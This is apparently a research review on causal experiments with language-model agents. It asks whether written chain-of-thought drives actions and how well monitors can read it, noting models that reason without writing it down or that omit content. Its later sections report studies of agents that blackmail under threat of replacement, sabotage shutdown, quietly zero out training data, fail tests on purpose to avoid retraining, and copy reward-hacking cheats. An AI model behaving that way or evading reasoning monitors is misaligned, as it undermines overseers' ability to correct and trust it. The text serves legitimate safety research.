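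Richens and colleagues hope to use extracted world models to check the plans of agents that know more than their supervisors. The uncertainty about goals is a serious obstacle to this, in addition to the number of experiments required.

The remedy in the maze was to train on layouts where the floor and the reward did not match. Here, developers would have to reward true answers in cases the evaluator gets wrong, which requires knowing the truth. They can partly solve this by having experts grade answers that would fool a novice. This rules out an agent that imitates novices, but not one that imitates experts. Better instruments also help. For example, Johann Galle used a telescope in 1846 to observe Neptune, whose existence had previously only been inferred. But instruments will probably never make every fact of interest observable.

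The remaining option is a training strategy that distinguishes an honest agent from a simulator that gives the same answers. The paper offers no such strategy, but it suggests studying feedback based on interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings. Because the two agents behave identically in training, the feedback would have to detect a difference in how they arrive at their answers.

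## Whether a language model's written reasoning causes its actions

An honest agent and a simulator of its evaluator can reach the same answers by different processes. Language models seem to make this difference easy to see, because most recent ones write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. Developers already use other models to check this text for signs of trouble. How much they can learn from it depends on whether the text helps cause the action and whether it mentions what caused the action. These two conditions are easy to confuse.

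### The text as a mediator

A causal graph of a reasoning agent has an arrow from the prompt to the written reasoning and another from the reasoning to the action, so *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) treats the reasoning as a mediator. The graph also has a direct arrow from the prompt to the action, since the model can still see the prompt when it acts. The model's internal computation produces both the reasoning and the action. If that computation settles on an action as soon as the model has read the prompt, the model may write reasoning that argues for the action and then take it. The reasoning would then match the action without having affected it.

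Text is easier to intervene on than most mediators. A standard transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, passes nothing from one token to the next that it could not recompute from the prompt and the text so far. An experimenter can therefore set the text to r by placing r after the prompt x and letting the model continue:

P(a | x, do(text = r)) = P(a | x, text = r)

Given one exact prompt and one exact reasoning text, a model is equally likely to take an action whether it wrote the text itself or someone else inserted it. Confounding returns when many texts are compared by a feature they share. In *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), a model screened job applications. It rejected the candidate 99% of the time when its reasoning contained "Therefore, the answer is no", but writing that sentence had almost no effect on the decision because the earlier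 reasoning had already determined it.

The text influences the action if replacing it, with the prompt unchanged, changes the probabilities of the possible actions. Faithfulness is a different property. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, take their definition from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who describe it as a match between an explanation and the model's true reasoning process. In causal terms, this amounts to two requirements. Anything the text gives as a reason must be something whose removal would change the action, and anything whose removal would change the action must appear in the text. A text that meets only the first requirement is accurate but incomplete. (If several reasons were each sufficient, the analyst has to remove them together, as with the two requests to delete a file.)

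An agent's written reasoning can be faithful, in the sense that it correctly names the cause of an action, without influencing the action. Suppose an agent writes that the user asked it to delete a file, and then deletes the file. If the experimenter replaces the text with three dots, the agent still deletes the file. If the experimenter removes the user's request, the agent doesn't delete the file. The request therefore caused the deletion, but not through the written reasoning.

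### Hints that the text leaves out

Macar and colleagues found the opposite case, in which the written reasoning influences the answer but doesn't mention what influenced the reasoning. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they picked one piece of the model's reasoning that led to the hinted answer and never mentioned the hint. They then added its first sentence, its first two sentences and so on to a prompt without the hint, and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times from each point.

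The more of the text Macar and colleagues moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, which suggests that the hint had biased many small choices along the way. For example, the word "Wait", which such models often write when they start to check themselves, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. They call this "nudged reasoning" and point out that it may contain no lie for a reader to find.

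The experiment doesn't show how much of the hint's effect went through the text, because the researchers chose texts that had ended in the hinted answer, and such texts favour that answer whatever prompted them. To measure this amount, called the natural indirect effect, researchers would randomly sample all the texts the model writes when it sees the hint and insert them into the prompt without the hint. If the hint raised the rate of answer B from 10% to 50%, and the sampled texts raised it to 40% without the hint, the text would account for 30 of the 40 percentage points.

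In the hiring experiment, Qwen3-8B received the same résumé under names that suggested different ethnicities and genders. In a regression, the kinds of sentences in the reasoning, such as remarks that a candidate was overqualified, accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women and White men. Reasoning texts almost never mention ethnicity or gender in such tasks. The 77.5% is an average over eight résumés, and the mediation was statistically significant for only five of them. The regression used the reasoning texts as generated, without editing them.

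Researchers have used planted hints to test faithfulness since a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues. The usual test counts a text as unfaithful if the hint changes the answer but the text does not mention the hint. By this test, Zaman and Srivastava found at least 80% of the relevant texts from three small models unfaithful, but they argue that many were merely incomplete. When they replaced such texts with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one, so the texts had some effect on the answers.

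They also measured how often the model mentioned the hint at least once when it answered the same question several times. For the professor's hint and the model Gemma-3-4B, this figure approached 90% with 16 attempts. If the model were equally likely to mention the hint on every question, each text would mention it only about 13% of the time. More attempts hardly raised the figure for hints hidden in formatting or metadata. Whether reasoning that omits the hint is incomplete or unfaithful matters to someone studying how models reason, but an overseer who reads one text and needs to know about the hint is equally uninformed in both cases.

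### What each intervention can establish

In 2023, to test whether a language model's written reasoning influences its answer, Lanham and colleagues corrupted the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. Researchers now have more methods to choose from.

| Intervention | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the text with dots | whether the action depends on having the text | which part of the text matters |
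| Cut the text short and force a choice | which action the model favours at that point | what it would have chosen after more reasoning |
| Insert or change a sentence | whether that sentence can redirect the action | whether the model would ever write it |
| Transplant text from another prompt | whether the text can outweigh the prompt | whether the model follows the text's facts or its arguments |
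| Regenerate the text from a chosen sentence | the effect of sentences the model does write | the effect of sentences it never writes |
| Plant a hint in the prompt | whether the text mentions a known influence | how that influence reached the action |
| Change internal activations | whether a particular internal feature affects the text or the action | if nothing happens, whether the edit missed its target |

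Only the last of these reaches the computation that produces both the text and the action. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) changed internal features that a model used both when it wrote out its reasoning first and when it answered directly. The changes affected the answer similarly in both cases, which suggests that the same information can reach an answer with or without going through the written reasoning.

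### The belief-action gap

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these methods. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, the model that collected useless keys in Arghal and colleagues' mazes. It had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a 9-by-9 grid written as text. The layout never changed, so two decisions could differ only in where the agent stood, whether it had the key and whether the door was open.

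The researchers took the prompt from one decision, A, and added the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning from another decision, B, which had ended in a different move. They then made the model choose a move immediately. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave B's move an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of B's reasoning was added, and A's move 0.13 to 0.17.

The transplanted text clearly outweighed the prompt, even though the prompt showed the true state of the grid. But such a text describes the situation as well as arguing for a move. About 68% of the sentences the model writes before settling on a move describe its surroundings, so B's text probably described the model's position in decision B as its current one. If the model relied on that description, B's move was a sensible choice.

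The first tenth of the text worked about as well as the first nine-tenths. This is also odd, because with the matching prompt, the model gives its eventual move an average probability of only 0.35 during the first tenth of its reasoning. The mismatched pairs may have come from unusually clear-cut decisions.

In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the model partway through its reasoning, added a sentence asserting that its second-favourite move was correct, and then made it choose a move. The table covers the 201 cases in which the suggested move differed from the one the model had eventually made.

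| Probability of the eventual move before the addition | Model switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the model's preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. The text had less influence as the model became more confident, with a correlation of −0.42 between confidence and switching moves. Part of this trend reflects how far the reasoning had progressed, since the correlation was −0.18 after adjusting for position in the text.

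The model may have just repeated the last direction it had read. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) tested this possibility in models that choose movements from images and instructions. Replacing the reasoning with a plausible but wrong line of thought damaged the decisions almost exactly as much as inserting a fixed text, so these models were apparently following the conclusion rather than copying words. In the grid experiment, the model had to choose immediately after the added sentence, and it might have rejected the suggestion if it had been able to continue reasoning.

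Okcu and colleagues forced the model to choose a move at many points in the original texts to track how its preference changed. The preferred move changed six times on average, typically for the last time about halfway through the text. When the text announced a decision, the preference had nearly always stopped changing earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

The second half of the reasoning may still affect the choice. The measure looks back from the end and marks the last change in the preferred move, which is not necessarily when the model decided. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, there was a 9% chance that the preferred move would still change. The added sentences also show that text can redirect a choice that looks nearly certain.

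**The gap itself.** The study's title refers to the value an agent loses by not acting on its own beliefs. The researchers estimated the model's belief q about the state from its activations, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each state, g. If T(s, a) is the state that follows from making move a in state s, the gap is

R = max over a′ of E_q[g(T(s, a′))] − E_q[g(T(s, a))]

The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, however, the probe's exact accuracy at reading the agent's position from the activations fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. Okcu and colleagues infer that reasoning made the moves more consistent with the model's information without making that information more precise.

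This depends on rather weak estimates. The inferred values predicted 29.2% of unseen moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. The researchers fitted the two sets of values separately, so the gap may have narrowed partly because the second set fitted better.

More direct evidence came from asking the model about its surroundings. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but in only 14 of those cases did its reports also change from correct to incorrect or the reverse. In three cases, it walked into a wall that it correctly reported was there. But these questions required separate runs and may have drawn out knowledge that the model didn't use when it moved.

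Okcu and colleagues also tried to control the model's move by editing its activations. They could read how decided the model was from its activations at the last 12 tokens of reasoning. Shifting those activations in the direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random shift of the same size. Replacing the activations at all 12 tokens with those from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases.

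The researchers conclude only that these edits failed to control the move, not that the model ignores the information. They had also selected the site because it showed how decided the model was, rather than which move it favoured. The result still resembles Arghal and colleagues' failure to change moves by editing one layer of the model's internal map.

### Causal state binding

An agent's records often contain one item that ought to decide what it does next, such as a ban on a certain action. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) measures whether agents follow that item and ignore irrelevant ones. "Causal" here refers to the experimenter's changes to the prompt and the records in it, and Jia makes no claim about whether the model's reasoning causes its actions. In the graph, the study measures the prompt's effect on the action through all routes combined.

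In each trial, the model picks one of six actions: choose option A, choose option B, veto, defer, recall an earlier commitment, or mark the case as invalid. The deciding item may be a reason, a memory, a ban or a record of the agent's own past. The experimenter fixes the correct action in advance and keeps this label out of the prompt. The score is

P(correct action | deciding item changed) − P(action changed needlessly | irrelevant cue changed)

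Agents that ignore everything and agents that react to everything both score about zero. Across 57,816 scored records, agents with structured records scored higher than highly random agents in all seven datasets. Removing the record of reasons or the record of bans also lowered the corresponding score in all seven.

The more demanding controls changed only the deciding information. When Jia removed it, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 3.7%. Replacing it with information from a different event lowered accuracy by an average of 89.5 percentage points across four open-weight models. Accuracy would not drop this much if the models relied on the prompt's format or on which actions are usually right.

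GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3-Max were right every time when given only the deciding item, while the best prompt without it reached 20.8% accuracy. The perfect score is not very impressive, because the item contained the code for the action and the models only had to follow a clear instruction. It is more useful to know that they often followed an item from the wrong event, GPT-5.4-mini in 95.8% of trials and Qwen3-Max in 53.3%. A simple check that the item belonged to the current event cut both figures to 3.3%.

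Jia also tested the binding score on a practical task, in which six models read 300 reports of software faults and named the files that needed changing. A predictor of success based on the model's identity, its confidence and several other measures had an AUC of 0.873, meaning it ranked a random success above a random failure 87.3% of the time. Adding the binding score raised the AUC to 0.935. The score is therefore a useful sign of reliability, at least for finding the right file. Jia also examined whether the agents could then fix the fault, but only in separate, exploratory checks.

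Okcu and colleagues held the prompt fixed and changed the reasoning, while Jia changed the prompt and let the reasoning and action change in response. An agent could get a perfect binding score even if its reasoning had no effect on its action, as long as the deciding item affected the action directly.

### Sentences the model would not have written

Most of these interventions give the model text that it would probably never have produced. If the model's action stays the same, the text may be irrelevant to the action, or the model may have disregarded the new sentence because it was out of place. If the action changes, the new sentence may have confused the model.

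*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) shows that both worries are realistic. Models often still reached the right answer after the experimenters altered their reasoning, but inserting random text or characters often made the remaining reasoning more than 50% longer. Paraphrasing, which was meant to preserve the meaning, shortened the remaining reasoning by about 60% for most models and made their answers less robust, apparently because the new wording expressed less doubt.

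Macar and colleagues used resampling to avoid inserting text the model didn't write in that context. They stopped the model at a chosen sentence, had it write many alternatives, kept those with the desired meaning, such as doubt or an ethical concern, and let it continue from there. In scenarios where an agent could blackmail someone or expose private information, they compared these sentences with handwritten ones and with sentences taken from other models or other runs.

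The handwritten sentences had almost no effect on the final decision, while some kinds of resampled sentence stopped the behaviour completely. The difference was smaller in the lines immediately after the insertion. In the blackmail scenario, 67.4% of resampled sentences and 64.7% of handwritten ones changed the plan in those lines, so the model presumably later undid many of the changes that the handwritten sentences caused.

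A language model carries nothing forward except the text, so a sentence it wrote has the same effect as an identical sentence that someone inserted. Choosing sentences by their meaning therefore doesn't bring back the confounding that would arise with people, because people who voice doubts already differ from those who don't. However, a sentence that expresses doubt may also contain other content that affects what the model does, and resampling cannot test a thought that the model never writes.

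Removing a thought is harder than adding one, because the model may come back to it a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore keep resampling until nothing similar appears in the rest of the text, and then measure

D = KL( p(action | the thought is absent throughout) ‖ p(action | the thought is present) )

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions are the same. The researchers tested statements of self-preservation in the blackmail scenario, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". In four models, these statements disappeared after one to four rounds, and the KL divergence was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect.

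The measurements suggest that stating a self-preservation motive in the written reasoning had little effect on the model's actions, although a reader would naturally have taken it for the motive. Macar and colleagues warn that these results do not rule out a corresponding motive inside the network. If the prompt alone were enough to produce one, deleting every mention of self-preservation from the text would leave the direct path from prompt to action untouched.

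### Overseers who read the reasoning

A model's written reasoning can help an overseer catch harmful actions even if it does not cause them. If the same internal computation produces both a written plan to delete the backups and the deletion itself, the plan is still a good warning. The warning is more dependable when the model cannot do the task without the text, because some of the necessary steps then have to appear in it. If the text has no effect on what the model does, further training could change it completely without making the model any worse at its task.

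The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, studies how far overseers can rely on such warnings. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Written reasoning is part of that evidence, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* notes that monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

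AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), says some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

One of these properties is the need to write things down. The institute gave models mathematics problems without letting them write any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. For models tested earlier, the limit was about six minutes. The result shows how much a model can work out on the direct path from prompt to action, without any text, but it does not show that the model ignores its reasoning when it does write some.

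The other property is that models have little control over what their reasoning contains. Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The test covered only explicit instructions, so it doesn't show how often models leave content out in ordinary use. In March 2026, OpenAI found models' reasoning generally easy to monitor. But by September, OpenAI reported in its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, that the model's reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs.

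OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, links a model's ability to work without written reasoning and its ability to control that reasoning to different stages of development. Models whose initial training made them better at predicting text could do more without written reasoning, and some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their reasoning. The researchers call both abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

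draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that better text prediction and unwritten reasoning go together, and concludes that the first leads to the second. That is plausible, but successive models improve in many ways at once, and a correlation between them cannot show which improvement was responsible.

The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which reading the reasoning can fail: the text lacks the relevant information, the text contains it but is hard to understand, or the text states it clearly but the monitor still draws the wrong conclusion. To address the first failure, the paper proposes an added training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This stage does not use a monitor, so the model does not learn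 to satisfy one.

Bakker and Anwar, two of the researchers, report that this training improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning earlier training had made less informative. Text that only stated the answer, like "Therefore, the answer is no" in the hiring experiment, would also be informative in this sense. It is therefore encouraging that, in models with undamaged reasoning, the training also made the text matter more to the final answer. We still don't know whether the gains would last through further training, especially as models become able to do more without writing anything down.

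## Experiments on why language-model agents misbehave

When overseers can't rely on an agent's written reasoning to learn why it misbehaved, they can change the agent's situation and see whether the misbehavior still happens. Most safety evaluations only put a model in a tempting situation and count how often it misbehaves.

Counting how often an agent misbehaves does not show why it does. In a 2026 case study from Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Pro undermined a training experiment by replacing some of the data with zeros, and disclosed this only when someone asked directly. It may have objected to the research or misunderstood the task, and developers would respond differently to each. *Model Incrimination* (2026) argues that a concerning act can have a benign cause such as confusion, so the act alone does not establish that a model is misaligned.

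### From a count to a cause

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute built a test in which an AI assistant chooses which workplace messages a chief executive should see. One message recommends discontinuing the assistant, which sometimes leaves it out. An experiment to find out why would go roughly like this:

1. Name the rival explanations. The assistant may be protecting itself, or it may just be bad at judging which messages matter.
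2. Find a change on which they disagree. If the message recommended discontinuing some other product, an assistant that was protecting itself would pass it on more often, while a poor judge of importance would leave it out as often as before.
3. Randomise which version each run gets.
4. Repeat the runs, because a language model may act differently each time.
5. Report the uncertainty. If the assistant hid the threatening message in 20 of 100 runs and the harmless one in 10 of 100, the 95% interval for the difference would run from just above zero to about 20 percentage points.

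The grid-world experiments followed the same steps, apart from the last.

### Goal conflict and the threat of replacement

Anthropic's 2025 experiments on agentic misalignment are the best known of this kind. Fortune (2025) reported that most leading models turned to unethical means, often blackmail, when their goals or existence were under threat. In the main scenario, an agent called Alex reads a company's email and finds information it could use to blackmail an executive. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, a follow-up on small models, identifies two pressures on Alex, the company's plan to replace it and the company's move to a global strategy that conflicts with Alex's goal of serving American interests.

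The Anthropic researchers separately varied the two pressures, the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals. Blackmail under either pressure alone would show that the other isn't necessary, and blackmail under neither would point to something else in the scenario, such as the easily discovered secret. Some models blackmailed under the threat of replacement alone, which looked like self-preservation. However, replacing an agent also endangers whatever work it is doing. To distinguish self-preservation from a motive to protect that work, an experimenter has to promise that the successor will carry it on.

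The small-model study also separates noticing an opportunity from taking it. Ministral 8B recognised that it could blackmail someone in 99 of 100 responses but did so in only 18. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* varies the chance of getting caught by stating a probability of an audit in the prompt, from 0 to 0.95. As the probability rose, harmful behaviour in three frontier models fell by 18 to 49 percentage points. Including zero is a good choice because it lets the researchers change the probability without changing whether the prompt mentions audits.

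*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the message-sorting test, warns that the way researchers choose scenarios can bias their results. Models rarely misbehave in a first draft of a scenario, so researchers rewrite it until they do. Suppose they try many versions of a scenario with a threat, keep the one with the most misbehaviour, and then remove the threat. Misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because they selected a version for its particular combination of details, and almost any change will disrupt that combination. The paper calls this circular analysis. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced it by tuning their scenarios on randomly chosen models and combinations of features, so that the tuning did not favour the versions with a threat.

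They then randomised 12 features independently in 11 scenarios and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. They fitted the probability of a bad act as

P(bad act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂)))

where F₁ to F₁₂ are the features, each c is the contribution of one feature, and b sets the base rate for a given model and scenario. This measures effects in odds. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 33% to 50% both roughly double the odds, although the second is 17 times as large in percentage points.

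AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour* reports that giving the model a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with the humans', raised the odds of misbehaviour by a factor of about 1.5. When either feature had a clear effect on a model in a given scenario, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Threats had less consistent effects. The overall direction of the effects agrees with Anthropic's results.

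The models misbehaved about as often when the bad act would achieve nothing, which is some evidence against the idea that they were calculating consequences. *Instrumental Choices* found a clearer drop in misbehaviour when a forbidden step stopped being useful. The two results may differ because Järviniemi and colleagues often signalled usefulness subtly but spelled out threats and conflicts over several paragraphs.

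AISI also compared features that should matter to an agent pursuing its own goals with features that should not, such as the date or general instructions about conduct. Each group accounted for about half of the variation that the features explained. I would not read much into this even split because, as AISI acknowledges, choosing different features would have changed it.

A clear effect can still have an innocent explanation. In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips. Recent Claude models almost always sent it when the scenario included no conflict over goals. When there was a conflict, they often asked the user for clarification first, which counted as failing to send it. The conflict caused the change, but the models may have just been checking before acting in a tense situation.

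### Shutdown resistance

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported in 2025 that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of mathematics problems. Many people attributed this to a survival drive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025) tests that explanation against a more mundane one, that the models had received two conflicting instructions and it was unclear which took priority.

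In DeepMind's version, Gemini 2.5 Pro used a command to fetch problems one at a time. After the third request, a message warned that the next request would shut the machine down. The researchers counted the model as compliant only if it made that request immediately, so even looking around the file system first counted as non-compliance. They ran each version 1,000 times.

| What the model was told | Complied |
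|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| Shutdown may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, in 500 runs each. (The true failure rate could still be up to about 0.3% after 1,000 perfect runs, or 0.6% after 500.)

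The last row is the best evidence against a survival drive, because a model that valued its own survival would have as much reason to resist after finishing the task as before. The fourth row is weaker evidence because the model already complied in every run once it knew which instruction took priority, so a mild preference for survival could have gone undetected. Threatening replacement in the second version, where 16% of runs still failed, would have been a more sensitive test.

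One commenter on the post objected that ambiguous instructions are the wrong explanation. The commenter argued that the model worked out that staying on would help it finish its task, which is exactly the reasoning people worry about, and that a firm instruction merely outweighed it. Another commenter replied that this is a narrow inference about one task, and that the results provide no evidence of a general tendency to seek survival.

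The experiment fits both descriptions. Letting the model finish its task first resembles Ward and colleagues' test of intention, which guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent still acts. The resistance disappeared, so the model was probably resisting in order to finish the task. In this setting, that rules out survival as an end in itself but not as a means, which may also worry an overseer.

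Ambiguous instructions do not explain every model's behaviour. *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, by Palisade, reports that OpenAI's reasoning models often resisted shutdown even when given clearer instructions. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% with stricter wording. When DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment, they worked less well than DeepMind's own.

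*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. The models obeyed the shutdown instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which is surprising because developers normally put their most important rules there. When behaviour is this sensitive to wording, the conclusion drawn from a single pair of prompts can depend heavily on which pair is chosen.

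### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent's situation can include other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies reward hacking, or getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid fixed the design, sample size and main comparisons of each experiment before running it.

Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test had a wrong expected answer, so correct code failed that test. Agents were not allowed to treat test inputs specially and were told to stop and explain if they could not do the task. A cheating agent wrote code that returned that test's wrong answer. In teams, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, with each submission labelled accepted or rejected.

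In teams whose records filled up with real submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheating accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect of seeing a cheat. Nobody assigned agents to see one, and a problem that tempts one agent to cheat will tempt the next, so differences between problems are a likely confounder. In these teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Honest examples alone probably didn't bring that rate down to 4%. More likely, honest records built up mainly on problems where few agents were inclined to cheat.

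Vaid's later experiments avoid this by planting the record. They used the same model, gpt-5.6-luna.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Empty record, no statement about acceptance | 6% |
| Alone, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Planted record with no accepted cheats | 44% |
| Planted record with one accepted cheat | 96% |
| Accepted cheat, with a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
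| Cheat reviewed by another AI, which nearly always rejected it | 34% |

One sentence about how acceptance worked had a large effect before any agent had seen a cheat. Seeing an accepted cheat then raised the rate by another 52 percentage points. The rate also jumped in two other models, from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra.

Agents might copy an accepted cheat because they infer that cheating is allowed, or just because it shows them how to do it. To separate these explanations, Vaid changed only the label on the code. The odds of copying were about 22 times as high when the cheat was labelled accepted as when it was labelled rejected, had its acceptance reversed, or had no label (95% interval 11 to 44). But most agents also copied a cheat labelled rejected, which permission alone cannot explain. Showing lone agents a working cheat with no author or label raised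 cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, so seeing the method seems to have some effect too.

An early experiment removed the label and the sentence about acceptance together. When Vaid removed them separately, copying fell from 81 of 84 agents to 74 without the label and to 68 without the sentence, so neither accounts for most of the copying by itself.

Vaid then gave agents a second problem and an empty record. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started the first problem with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect depended on the first agent's conversation.

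Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while agents without one cheated 2% of the time, although this difference may again partly reflect which problem each network was working on. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

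An honest agent's warning in the team chat helped, but its effect depended on when it came. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% for a cheat that the system had already accepted. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

About four-fifths of the agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna, so the finer results may not hold for other models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so models from the same developer may differ in this respect.

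### Edits that change several things at once

Editing a prompt usually changes more than the one feature being tested. The translation request to GPT-4 had this problem, and *Why Did My Model Do That*, by Aditya and Gerson, gives measured examples. In one of its environments, a model has to find a secret number from unreliable hints, but the program's code reveals which file contains the answer. Kimi K2 Thinking read the file in 76.8% of runs. Presenting the task as a casual game instead of a serious assessment reduced this to 56.5%. But the casual version also led the model to reason more often that the task might be a puzzle with a hidden trick, which encourages looking in files. The edit removed one cause of reading the file and added another, so the drop probably understates the effect of the serious setting.

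An edit can also fail to do what its author intended. DeepSeek R1 took an arithmetic test after reading that a score above 50% would lead to retraining instead of deployment, and it failed on purpose in about 60% of runs. This might be self-preservation, or R1 might have thought that the user wanted a low score. With an added sentence saying that the testers wanted to measure its maximum ability, R1 still failed on purpose in 34.9% of runs, because it often read the sentence and found reasons to disregard it.

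Gerson and Aditya report in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* that two more thorough edits brought the rate down to 6.5% and 4.2%. They conclude that R1 was confused about what the user wanted. That is plausible, but both edits made the threat of retraining less prominent as well as making the user's wishes clearer. One marked the passage about retraining as something for models to ignore, and the other moved it to a list of changes at the bottom of the file. Testing a version that makes the user's wishes clear but keeps the threat prominent would separate the two effects.

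One cause can also mask the effect of another. In a third environment, Kimi K2.5 was improving a company's funding email when it discovered that the company's main client used the product for surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model told the investors in 65% of runs. When the researchers changed the client's country from Myanmar to Sweden, the rate fell only to 59%. After they had removed several other reasons for concern, the same change lowered the rate from 19% to 3%.

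The odds fall by about a quarter in the first case and by almost nine-tenths in the second. A formula like Järviniemi and colleagues', which gives each feature one fixed effect on the odds, would average the two effects.

Aditya and Gerson's remedies take a lot of work. They read the model's reasoning to check that the model interpreted an edit as intended, try several unrelated edits aimed at the same cause, and test edits both alone and in combination. They also asked Kimi K2.5 for its reasons. All of its answers mentioned protecting investors and 84% mentioned ethics, but removing the ethical content had the largest effect of any single edit.

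### Models that suspect a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better, or may act to fit what it thinks is the test's purpose. In DeepMind's shutdown experiment, Gemini questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply. After it was told to comply, it questioned this in 89% of the remaining failures.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested confounds the experiment when the edit under study also changes that suspicion. Järviniemi and colleagues found that features such as a goal conflict or human oversight could change the odds of Claude 4.5 models mentioning a test by up to about a factor of two. A drop in bad behaviour after an edit might then come from the added suspicion.

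One remedy is to discard every run in which the model mentions a test. Aditya and Gerson did this in the funding-email study, after checking that behaviour was nearly the same in runs with and without such remarks. Without that check, discarding runs can introduce a new bias, because an edit that changes how often the model suspects a test also changes which runs remain.

A model's failure to mention that it is being tested is weak evidence that it doesn't suspect a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found an internal signal that distinguishes tests from ordinary use in each of six open-weight models. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts contained no sign of awareness, and the strength of the signal barely predicted which responses did. The signal may partly reflect the style of the prompts, because the paper compared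 real conversations with benchmark questions. But adding it to the activations of four of the models made them more likely to talk about being tested, so it has some connection with what they say.

Experimenters can also randomise whether a model suspects it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' own values bias their answers, told models that the prompt was part of an evaluation, and the bias fell sharply. The paper argues that hidden suspicion was therefore unlikely to be causing the bias, since a model that already believed it was in a test would have learned nothing new. A better argument is that if believing in a test reduces the bias, unspoken suspicion in the original runs would have made the bias look smaller than it is. But announcing the test is also a hint to behave well, so it may do more than change whether the model believes it is being tested.

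### From the test to deployment

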